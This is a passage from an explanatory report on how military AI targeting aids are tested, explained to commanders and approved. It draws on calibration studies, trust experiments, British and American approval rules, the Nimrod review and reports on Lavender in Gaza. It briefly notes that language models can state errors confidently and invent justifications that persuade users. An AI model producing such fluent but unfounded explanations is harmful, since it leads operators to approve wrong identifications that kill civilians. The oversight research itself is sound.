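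When officials put the chance that a statement was true at 90%, it was true 57% of the time. When they said 10%, it was true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain either way, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman gave each official a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability they stated and the truth, counted as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower is better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did have some knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit. Making every answer less certain would have improved the scores of 96% of them.

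Before answering, a randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier officials had been overconfident. Their scores averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest, where lower is better. That is a worthwhile gain for so little training, but the group still did worse than people who answered 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so the study can't show whether the improvement lasts.

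Friedman also asked some officials to answer in words. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, and statements they gave a "remote" chance were true 12% of the time. Friedman concludes that the format made no meaningful difference to the bias, which is hard to reconcile with the 2017 finding that numbers make it worse. The survey didn't define the words exactly, so the comparison is rough. The dispute is about people who have to guess a probability, which a staff officer reporting a measured error rate doesn't have to do. For that officer, the 2017 results for readers favour giving commanders the number.

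These results come from quick, intuitive answers to survey questions. Friedman cites a Canadian study of 1,514 forecasts that a government intelligence unit made in its real work, which found the opposite problem, underconfidence. The 57% figure therefore doesn't tell us how often an analyst who feels 90% sure of having identified a launcher is right. It is still a good reason to measure that analyst's calibration as well as the software's, particularly where decisions are too quick for anything except intuition.

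The surveys revealed another bias that matters for targeting. Friedman asked half the participants questions such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked the other half the same questions with the names reversed. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%, and exceeded 100% for 244 of 280 questions. People seem to find it easier to imagine that a statement is true than that it is false.

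When an analyst sees an object in a yellow box marked "launcher", the software has already suggested an answer. Friedman recommends judging several possibilities together. The analyst might give the object a 60% chance of being a launcher, 30% farm machinery and 10% something else. That is harder to do when looking only for signs of a launcher.

### Model cards and assurance cases

A model card is a short standard record of an AI model, including its intended use, training data and known limitations. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their sample card, for software that detects smiles in photographs, breaks down error rates by age and sex. It shows that the software wrongly labels older men as smiling much more often than it does other people, which an average over everyone would have hidden. A card for targeting software could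 similarly break down errors by terrain, weather and type of building.

Model cards go out of date as the models' performance changes. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the UK's Alan Turing Institute, cites research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases, as new data drifted away from the data they had been trained on. A card also describes only the model, not the analysts who check its output or the process it would replace, so it can supply only part of a comparison with that process.

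An assurance case is an argument, with evidence for and against, that a system can be trusted for a stated use. It starts with a specific claim, for instance that the software and an analyst together misidentify no more than 1% of harmless vehicles in open desert by day. The assessor then breaks this down into the claims it depends on:

- The trial vehicles and conditions resembled those in the operation.
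- The analyst's check works as well at the operation's pace as it did in the trial.
- The supplier hasn't changed the model since the trial.
- The enemy hasn't learned how to fool it.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Identifying about 300 harmless vehicles without a mistake would support the 1% figure but not the last claim. A commander who can't read the whole case can still ask which claim has the weakest support. Larwood and colleagues suggest other questions that an assessor could turn into claims, such as whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, and whether a system gives the same answer when given the same input again. The second question matters for language models, which are designed to vary their answers.

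People may write an assurance case to support a conclusion they have already accepted. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case, an assurance case about safety, had missed the key dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. People could make the same assumption about a targeting system with a long run of apparently successful strikes, especially if nobody has investigated who was killed.

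### Telling senior officials about AI

Hughes and colleagues studied how senior British officials respond to intelligence that AI helped produce. The government's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned the work. The researchers interviewed 30 analysts and officials, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to an invented threat to an election. The officials received made-up results from a plausible AI classifier.

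Participants examined the AI's results much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and they wanted other sources to confirm its results before they took any serious action. A minority asked how the developers had trained and tested the model. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, and others dropped out of parts of it. One participant admitted to knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide.

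The exercise suggests that adding technical detail can discourage some of the people it is meant to inform from speaking up. But the exercise was small, the officials knew researchers were watching, and the study excluded tactical decisions. An officer with minutes to decide about a target may well behave differently.

The researchers recommend giving information in layers. Everyone would get a plain summary, with test results in an annex for those who want them, and an expert would brief officials just before an important decision. The researchers also propose that analysts condense a model's technical measurements into two, its accuracy and its past consistency, and then combine these into a single "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would help them choose the probability words and confidence statement in the final report.

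The layers are a good idea, but using the single rating for targeting would be a mistake. It would combine wrong identifications with missed threats, so a system that often misses launchers could get the same rating as one that often mistakes trucks for launchers, even though the two call for different decisions. It would also give readers another kind of "confidence" to distinguish from the others.

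The study recommended that PHIA produce standard terms for the limitations of AI, and a rule on when to tell readers that analysts had used AI. In March 2025 PHIA published its guidance on uncertainty and a set of Common Analytical Standards. Neither mentions AI, though internal guidance may. The standards tell analysts to record the methods they use, but let them decide whether to mention those methods in the report. A minister could therefore read an assessment that relied heavily on AI without learning this from the text.

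### Rewriting the warning

The warning at the start of this section, that the AI "may be unreliable in poor conditions", becomes usable once it includes the comparison. Here is an invented replacement, using the results of the earlier trial in which the AI with a quick check competed with a slower human review:

> We recommend using the AI with a quick human check to find launchers in open desert by day when they are likely to move before analysts can finish a full review, which is the next best option. In a trial with 80 launchers and 20 harmless vehicles, the AI and its check missed 8 launchers (10%, plausible range 4 to 19%), while the review missed 24 (30%, range 20 to 41%), many because they moved. The AI and its check wrongly identified 2 harmless vehicles (10%, range 1 to 32%), and the review wrongly identified 1 (5%, range 0 to 25%). The AI finds more launchers, but the trial was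 too small to show which option makes more wrong identifications. We tested the current version in clear weather, at 100 candidates a day. We have not tested it at night, in towns or against decoys, and we do not know whether its scores are calibrated for this area. This advice treats one wrong identification as being as bad as nine missed launchers. We would recommend the review instead if you consider it worse than 16 missed launchers, or if fewer than about 70% of candidates here turn out to be launchers. We would stop using the AI and retest it if the supplier updates the model or the daily number of candidates rises sharply.

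The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. They are so wide, at 1 to 32% and 0 to 25%, that two errors against one is little evidence of a real difference between the options. A commander who cares most about wrong identifications therefore has a reason to ask for a larger trial with more harmless vehicles.

The 70% figure comes from the same error rates. The AI makes 0.2 fewer misses per launcher than the review, but 0.05 more wrong identifications per harmless vehicle. If a wrong identification counts nine times as much as a miss, the AI is better only if there are at least 2.25 launchers for each harmless vehicle (9 × 0.05 ÷ 0.2), or about 69% of the total. The staff can check the share of launchers during the operation by following up a sample of candidates.

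The statement suits a commander deciding whether to use the system in an operation. An officer whose target is about to move has no time to read it and needs facts about that target. The officer could read the following message in a few seconds and see that the next step is to send the drone: "Probably a launcher (80%). Video is four hours old. Our threshold for striking is 90%. A drone can be there in ten minutes."

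## How do military users respond to what they are told about an AI's reliability?

A commander who reads that a program mislabels 2% of vehicles still has to decide when to accept its labels and when to side with an analyst who disagrees. Even an accurate warning is useless if people ignore it, and it can do harm by leading them to reject correct advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, sort responses to a machine's advice into four outcomes.

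| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person follows it | Correct use | Automation bias |
| The person rejects it | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion means relying on it less. One decision seldom proves either, because an analyst who is right 75% of the time should usually follow software that is right 95% of the time, and will sometimes be wrong as a result. To detect these biases, researchers need many decisions, or a task in which people could have seen the right answer for themselves.

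How much reliance is warranted depends on the person's accuracy as well as the machine's. Suppose an analyst with accuracy *a* and software with accuracy *b* disagree about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and the two make their mistakes independently, the probability that the software is right is:

*b*(1 − *a*) / [*b*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *b*)]

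For an analyst who is right 77% of the time, this comes to 73% if the software's accuracy is 90%, and 31% if it is 60%. The analyst should therefore switch to the software's answer in the first case and keep their own in the second. Neither figure meets the 90% threshold for firing used earlier. To apply this rule, analysts need to know their own accuracy as well as the software's, and few armies measure both.

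Trusting a military system too little or too much can kill the wrong people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and misidentified the plane. Overruling a machine can be dangerous, although people tend to think of it as the cautious choice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the opposite failure. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings made those accidents more likely.

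International guidance concentrates on automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much. A US-led declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training to reduce that bias. But an army that trained its crews only to doubt the machine could make errors like the one on the USS Vincennes more likely. The ship's crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after reporting that it was descending, although the ship's Aegis system correctly showed it climbing.

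### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took part in an experiment on how people respond to a simple statement about reliability. They judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden.

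After most answers, the cadet received advice and could keep or change the answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

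| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer on AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer on human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of easier trials with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice (same trials) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

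The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but it made little difference to them whether the advice came from an AI or a human. Neither factor had much effect on the public. The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates of changing answers (14% for cadets and 23% for the public), so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

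The cadets' response was sensible, but it doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad. The researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others. The cadets acted on what they were told about testing, and doing so protects them only when the information is true. A supplier's exaggerated claim would presumably have had the same effect.

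The table's percentages for following wrong advice come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. They count all of those rounds, including the roughly half in which the advice was right, which lowers them. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

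The figures for rejecting right advice are much harder to interpret. The cadets received AI advice in 516 of the easier rounds, and it was right in about 258 of them. The researchers counted 229 rejections of this right advice, or nearly nine in ten. A cadet who rejects right advice must have started with a wrong answer, so if all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers were wrong almost every time. Yet they had scored 77% in practice. Many of the 229 must therefore be cases where a cadet answered correctly, received advice that agreed and kept the answer. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but these counts don't support that. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

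It is also unclear why the cadets did better. The researchers suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may have helped. The cadets did know more about AI, but in the experiment neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. Skill at the task may also explain the difference. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also answered three years later than the public, after many people had started using chatbots. The course director invited 529 cadets, and the 236 who volunteered earned a small amount of course credit.

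Identifying an aircraft from its silhouette, which has a right answer, is also much simpler than making a targeting decision. No lives depended on the cadets' answers, and the cadets hadn't spent weeks watching the same system get things right. The experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine didn't alert them to it. For example, an analyst who has learned to look only at Maven's yellow boxes may miss a launcher that Maven hasn't marked.

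The experiment grew out of a larger study in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make people overconfident in it. But few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the study's factual questions correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. The label about testing did affect responses in the full sample, so the public as a whole doesn't share the indifference of the 702 young graduates and students.

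Other experiments gave people more specific information than a label. Spain and Bliss had 41 people look for targets using an imperfect aid that was presented as an expert or a novice and reported 25%, 50% or 75% confidence. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), they report that participants were more willing to comply with the highly confident expert. Canadian defence researchers told soldiers how reliable a simulated target detector was and whether it picked out friends or enemies more readily. Justin Hollands, one of the researchers, told Motherboard, for *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot?*, that participants who knew of this bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. They also detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whichever bias it had, but better detection does not by itself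 show that they were better at telling friends from enemies.

### Decisions to shoot

Experiments have found more reluctance to rely on AI when the decision is whether to kill someone. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from AI, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, according to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). A reader's comment on Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes this information as three pieces of source data for each strike.

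Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study. The result is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a computer, but weaker evidence that they rely on one appropriately, because officers could prefer human advice and still approve too many strikes from both sources. Suppose 60 of 100 proposed strikes are sound, and officers approve 85 when a person proposes them and 75 when AI does. They would still approve at least 15 unsound strikes proposed by AI. The preference for human advice is also not necessarily a mistake, since officers may reasonably ask for more evidence from a source whose errors they don't know.

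People may also behave differently when researchers aren't watching. *Black Box Warfare* mentions reports that operators in Gaza approved targets from Lavender, the Israeli system that rated people as likely militants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders chose to accept. If so, researchers would not find the source of the problem by testing individual operators. An operator who follows an order to approve every target above a certain score may have no automation bias, but the unit will still rely on the software too much if the commander set the score too low.

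An Australian experiment found that AI advice made no detectable difference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to imagine operating a remote gun to protect soldiers on patrol. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of a stranger approaching with a weapon or a harmless object, and clicked to shoot or let the clip run. Some clips had labels like those from object-detection software, and the labels could be wrong. The trainees' orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

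The trainees made many mistakes that a correct label might have prevented. In one series, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. In the sharper footage, according to the paper's statistical model, trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when it was a rifle but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera. Correct labels didn't significantly reduce such errors, and wrong labels didn't significantly increase them. The trainees clearly didn't defer to the software, though the sample was small enough to hide a moderate effect.

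The researchers had warned everyone that the labels could be inaccurate, and they suspect that some trainees responded by ignoring them. If so, the warning prevented automation bias but also made the software useless. Alternatively, people may trust their own eyes over a label. Every trainee received the warning, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Analysts who can't see the target and have only a fused summary of signals and images may depend on the software much more.

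Surveys of more senior officers measure what they think of AI, which may differ from how they use it. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems with varying features (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). The officers expressed more trust in systems with non-lethal purposes, greater precision, some human control and international oversight. Yet Lushenko warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) that officers may approve systems they distrust. The West Point results are another reason to be cautious about surveys. Cadets and the public had almost the same average trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the public followed wrong advice about twice as often.

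### When explanations persuade without informing

Language models can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* warns that they can state errors confidently, invent justifications and make users more willing to accept bad recommendations. The explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer, so a user who judges the answer by how sensible the explanation sounds may mostly be judging how well the model writes.

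Conversing with an AI system may make this worse. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, describe early products marketed as something like an all-purpose "battle buddy" that could identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to a drone. They worry that plain-language conversation encourages operators to treat such a system as a human companion and use it for tasks on which it has not been tested. Competence at one task is often a reasonable sign that a human colleague will be competent at the next, but it is a much less reliable sign for a language model.

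*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which reviews research on combining people and AI, cites an experiment on spotting disinformation in which written explanations could make non-experts more accurate overall but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. An invented targeting example shows how both can happen. Suppose software labels 100 candidates as threats and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, analysts accept 56 of the 80 correct labels and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. With fluent explanations, they accept 72 correct labels and 16 wrong ones. They are now right about 76 candidates instead of 68, but they wrongly identify twice as many as threats. If each wrong identification is as bad as nine missed threats, the total harm rises from the equivalent of 96 missed threats to 152.

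Testers who reported only the gain in accuracy would therefore recommend explanations that made targeting worse. Testers have to count separately how often people accept wrong advice and how often they accept right advice, both with and without the explanation.

An explanation is most useful when it makes a wrong answer easier to spot. "The vehicle's profile and position are consistent with a mobile launcher" sounds informed but gives the analyst nothing to check. An analyst who reads "The match rests on one image taken nine days ago" knows what to doubt. The extra information in the Israeli experiment seems closer to the second kind of explanation. It removed the participants' preference for human sources, but that alone doesn't show that they became better at rejecting unsound strikes.

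### What helps people check

According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, having people decide before they see an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance, whereas confidence figures and explanations don't reliably improve people's judgement of when to trust the AI and can make over-reliance worse. The West Point experiment had every participant decide first, which may partly explain why they followed wrong advice at low rates. Maven users see the yellow box at the same time as the image, so they might be more inclined to accept the AI's advice.

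Deciding first takes time, which partly defeats the purpose of software that searches more images than people can. A unit could still require it for the final identification of a building where people may be inside, but not for each of the thousands of images the software searched to find that building. Requiring too much checking may also lead people to rely on AI too little. The same review cites a study in which a transparent, step-by-step process reduced blind reliance on AI but carried this risk.

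Making checks easier may work better than urging people to be careful. The review points out that over-reliance is often a reasonable response to the time and effort checking takes, and an analyst with 72 seconds for a decision can't spend five minutes finding the original image. If the image, its date and the no-strike list appear beside the recommendation, the analyst can check at least those. *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022), a report for Australia's defence department, suggests that a less efficient algorithm may sometimes be preferable if it works more like a human decision-maker. An army might accept slightly less accurate software if people catch more of its errors. It would need to test the whole team to find out whether they do, particularly since the research in *Human-AI Complementarity* shows that people and AI together often do worse than one of them alone.

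Telling people where a system fails is more useful than telling them its average accuracy. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which teams performed better when people understood an AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI was no more accurate. Suppose software is right 95% of the time in open desert and 60% in towns, while an analyst is right 80% of the time in both. If four-fifths of the targets are in the desert, the software's average accuracy is 88%, and an analyst who knew only that average would follow it everywhere. An analyst who knew both figures could follow the software in the desert, use their own judgement in towns, and be right 92% of the time.

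Even accurate information about an AI's reliability can't keep people alert indefinitely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has approved 500 correct labels in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, so a better system's remaining errors may be harder to catch. A unit could test for this by mixing images with known wrong labels into the analysts' normal work and removing them before anyone could act on them. The share that analysts caught would show whether their review still worked, and if it fell, the commander would know to slow down before a real error got through.

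## Who should make the trade-off, and what must they understand?

In the earlier trial, AI with a quick check was the better option unless one wrong identification was worse than 16 missed threats. More testing can't settle how bad one error is compared with the other, so someone has to decide, and it is often unclear who. An engineer picks the score at which the software flags an object, an official approves the system, and a commander decides how long analysts have to check. All of them affect the balance between the two errors, and each can assume somebody else has considered it.

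### The British approval system

JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, requires a project team to assess the ethical risks at the start and again whenever the project changes materially. The team lists everyone the system could affect, including civilians and the targets of military action, and assesses the effect on each group. It then rates each use of AI from minor to critical, considering likelihood and impact together. The rating determines who must approve that use.

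| Rating | Who approves |
| --- | --- |
| Minor or moderate | The organisation responsible, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision to its ordinary business processes |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole ministry, such as its investment committee |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases ministers |

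For anything rated major or above, the team should also record why it chose AI over existing technology.

Each large organisation in the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). When an ethical risk conflicts with military effectiveness, the RAISO must ensure that someone identifies and manages the risks of the trade-off. Senior leaders, advised by suitably qualified and experienced staff, must review the ethical risks and keep evidence for their decisions. When a system moves from development into use, the outgoing RAISO must ensure that the receiving organisation has made clear who is accountable. The incoming RAISO must understand and accept the risk.

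The system's weak point is that the rating uses residual risk, which assumes that the safeguards work as intended. Suppose software wrongly nominates 10 of every 100 harmless buildings as targets, and the team expects analysts to catch nine of the ten. The expected residual error rate is 1%, which might lead to a moderate rating and keep the decision within the Army. If rushed analysts catch only three of the ten, the real rate is 7%, which might have sent the decision to ministers. But the moderate rating would keep the file from the senior official who would have asked whether the analysts had enough time. The directive gives special attention to AI in weapons and in novel or contentious uses, but referral to the top still depends on the rating. A simple fix would be to ignore any safeguard whose effect hasn't been measured when deciding who should approve a project.

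### From rules to practice

Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, has built a toolkit for these assessments. In the first stage, a team identifies the benefits, ethical risks and possible safeguards, using a five-question template, question sheets and a library of examples. If any ethical risk scores medium or higher, the team moves to a second stage and consults specialists and the people affected. High and very high risks need more senior approval, with support from ethics experts. The team logs the risks, expected benefits and safeguards.

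Dstl presented the toolkit to the ministry's outside ethics advisers in September 2024, and they discussed who would be responsible for updating the log and where the ministry would find the expertise, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a progress report based on statements from the RAISOs, describes the work as "at a formative stage" and names the supply of qualified staff as the most significant challenge. Over half of the organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. The report gives no example of a system that the process delayed, changed or stopped, so it is hard to tell whether the process affects decisions.

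The same report calls the RAISO's role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". RAISOs don't test or certify systems, and most risks stay with local teams unless a project's senior owner refers them upwards. A RAISO therefore checks that a trade-off has an owner but leaves the decision to somebody else. That is reasonable for an officer who covers the whole Navy, but it is hard to reconcile with the duty to understand and accept a system's risk at handover.

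The advisers returned to the subject in December 2025. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a suggestion that published case studies should show who makes decisions beyond the RAISOs. They also record a concern that AI used before the targeting stage can have an "invisible" influence on later decisions. For example, a commander may know that software nominated a building but not that other software translated the intercepted call behind the nomination, and so may unknowingly accept the risk of a translation error.

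### The American rules

Under the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012, amended 2023), assessors place each possible accident in a risk matrix, where any accident that could kill someone goes in the top severity category. The accident's position in the matrix determines whether its risk is high, serious, medium or low. Under Pentagon acquisition policy, a service's chief acquisition official decides whether to accept high risks, a program executive officer (who runs a group of related programmes) decides on serious ones, and the program manager decides on the rest. A representative of the troops who will use the equipment must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

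The users' agreement is a useful check because acquisition officials also answer for cost and schedule and have reasons to want a system fielded. This check works best for dangers to the users themselves, such as a gun that explodes, and less well for wrong identifications, which mostly kill other people.

It is unclear whether the standard covers wrong identifications. It counts "unintentional" deaths, and an assessor could argue either way about a family killed by a deliberate strike on a house mislabelled by software. If those deaths count, a system that nominates hundreds of targets a day would almost certainly cause one during its working life, and the decision would go to the most senior level. The standard also requires less analysis of software that informs an operator than of software that acts alone and could do equally severe harm. This makes sense only if the operator has the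 time and information to catch the software's mistakes.

A separate policy, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The policy exempts most semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive ones, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

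Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive doesn't cover decision support systems. A drone that picks its own targets may therefore need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, while software that proposes hundreds of targets a day to busy analysts does not. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close this gap. The software that selects targets and decides when to strike would count as a weapon system in its own right. That seems right for software that proposes targets, provided the definition excludes software that forecasts demand for spare parts, which would overwhelm the reviewers.

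The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define the phrase. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that the United States said in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. In the article's example of the trouble this can cause, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible if the drones hit something else.

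These rules may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgement.

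The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central store of reports on failures and near misses. Such records would help outsiders judge a process they can hardly see now. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that the department could not comment on reviews of particular weapons.

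### The Nimrod safety case

An approval process can have every required signature and still fail. Haddon-Cave's review of the 2006 Nimrod explosion describes one that did. The Ministry of Defence had hired BAE Systems to prepare the aircraft's safety case and QinetiQ to act as independent adviser. BAE left open more than 40% of the hazards it had identified and left more than 30% unclassified, and it did not disclose the scale of this at the meeting where it presented the work as complete. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to that meeting, failed to read BAE's reports and signed off the work. The ministry's own team, which had left the project to a relatively junior person with too little supervision, also signed off.

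Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The people with the authority to act did not understand the actual safety case, and each person who signed it could take the others' signatures as a reason to believe that someone had checked it. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", making them short and easy to understand, and relying less on outside contractors to produce them.

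The assurance case for a targeting model could pass between a supplier, an outside assessor and a command in much the same way. The officer who accepts the risk should refuse to sign until told how many hazards are still open, who closed the others and what evidence they had. Asking for this information doesn't require knowing how to train a neural network.

### Setting the balance in advance

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute that policymakers and designers should decide how to balance missed threats against wrong identifications before anyone uses an AI system. In his main example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers spot one. They can consider how it is moving, the time of day and whether it is near a known threat.

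Santoro argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide soldiers, a model can use them too, and that if they aren't, the soldiers are relying on intuition while tired and under stress. Unfamiliar situations are hard for a model, but Santoro sees no reason to expect a soldier with seconds to decide to do better. How much risk to civilians is tolerable is a question of doctrine, law and political accountability, which individual operators would answer inconsistently. Santoro would therefore have operators watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, rather than rely on them to overrule single decisions.

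The argument about consistency is a good one. If one officer considers a wrong identification as bad as nine missed threats and another considers it as bad as 60, the danger to the people in the van depends on who is on duty, and nothing about the van justifies that difference.

Policymakers can choose the weight years ahead, but the evidence a strike requires also depends on what share of suspect vans are threats, and somebody in the field has to estimate that. With a weight of nine, an officer must be 90% certain before striking. Reaching that certainty takes evidence 16 times as strong where one suspect van in five is a threat as where four in five are.

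Santoro's case against overruling the system applies to an operator who has no more information than the system does. Suppose software approves strikes on 100 vans, of which 90 carry fighters and 10 carry families. An operator who rejects 10 at random will, on average, spare one family and let nine threats go. With a weight of nine, striking a family's van counts as much as missing nine threats, so the benefit and harm cancel out. An operator with a live video feed that the software doesn't receive might instead reject six of the families' vans and three of the others. That prevents harm equivalent to 54 missed threats and lets three threats go. At that weight, vetoes are worth having if more than one in ten of the vans they spare is harmless, and a unit can measure that share in trials.

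Watching for patterns also helps, but it reveals errors slowly. If the share of wrong strikes doubles from 2% to 4%, a unit should expect two wrong strikes in its next 50 instead of one. No operator could distinguish that from bad luck, and the unit would learn of the errors only if someone found out who had died.

Military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. To assign accountability, Santoro would apply the same distinctions to the engineers who build a system and the officials who buy it. An engineer who ignored a known fault would be more culpable than one who followed the established procedure. Applying these distinctions requires records of who chose the settings and what they knew at the time.

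### Leaving it to the commander

A commander knows things that a policymaker can't know in advance, such as whether a launcher that escapes today will be easy to find tomorrow. The laws of war also place duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. Collateral damage procedures already let commanders approve expected civilian harm up to a limit that depends on their rank. CSET recommends that commanders prepare their forces to adjust a decision support system's settings as conditions change and as the commanders become willing to accept more or less risk.

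A commander who can make the settings stricter can usually make them looser too, and reports about Lavender's ratings of suspected militants in Gaza raise this concern. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army approved wide use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred nominations and finding about 90% correct. According to the report, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people, and officers lowered the score required for an attack on days when they were short of targets. The army reportedly also allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

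The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. If that is right, the 10% error rate applies to an early list, and later checks may have removed many of its mistakes.

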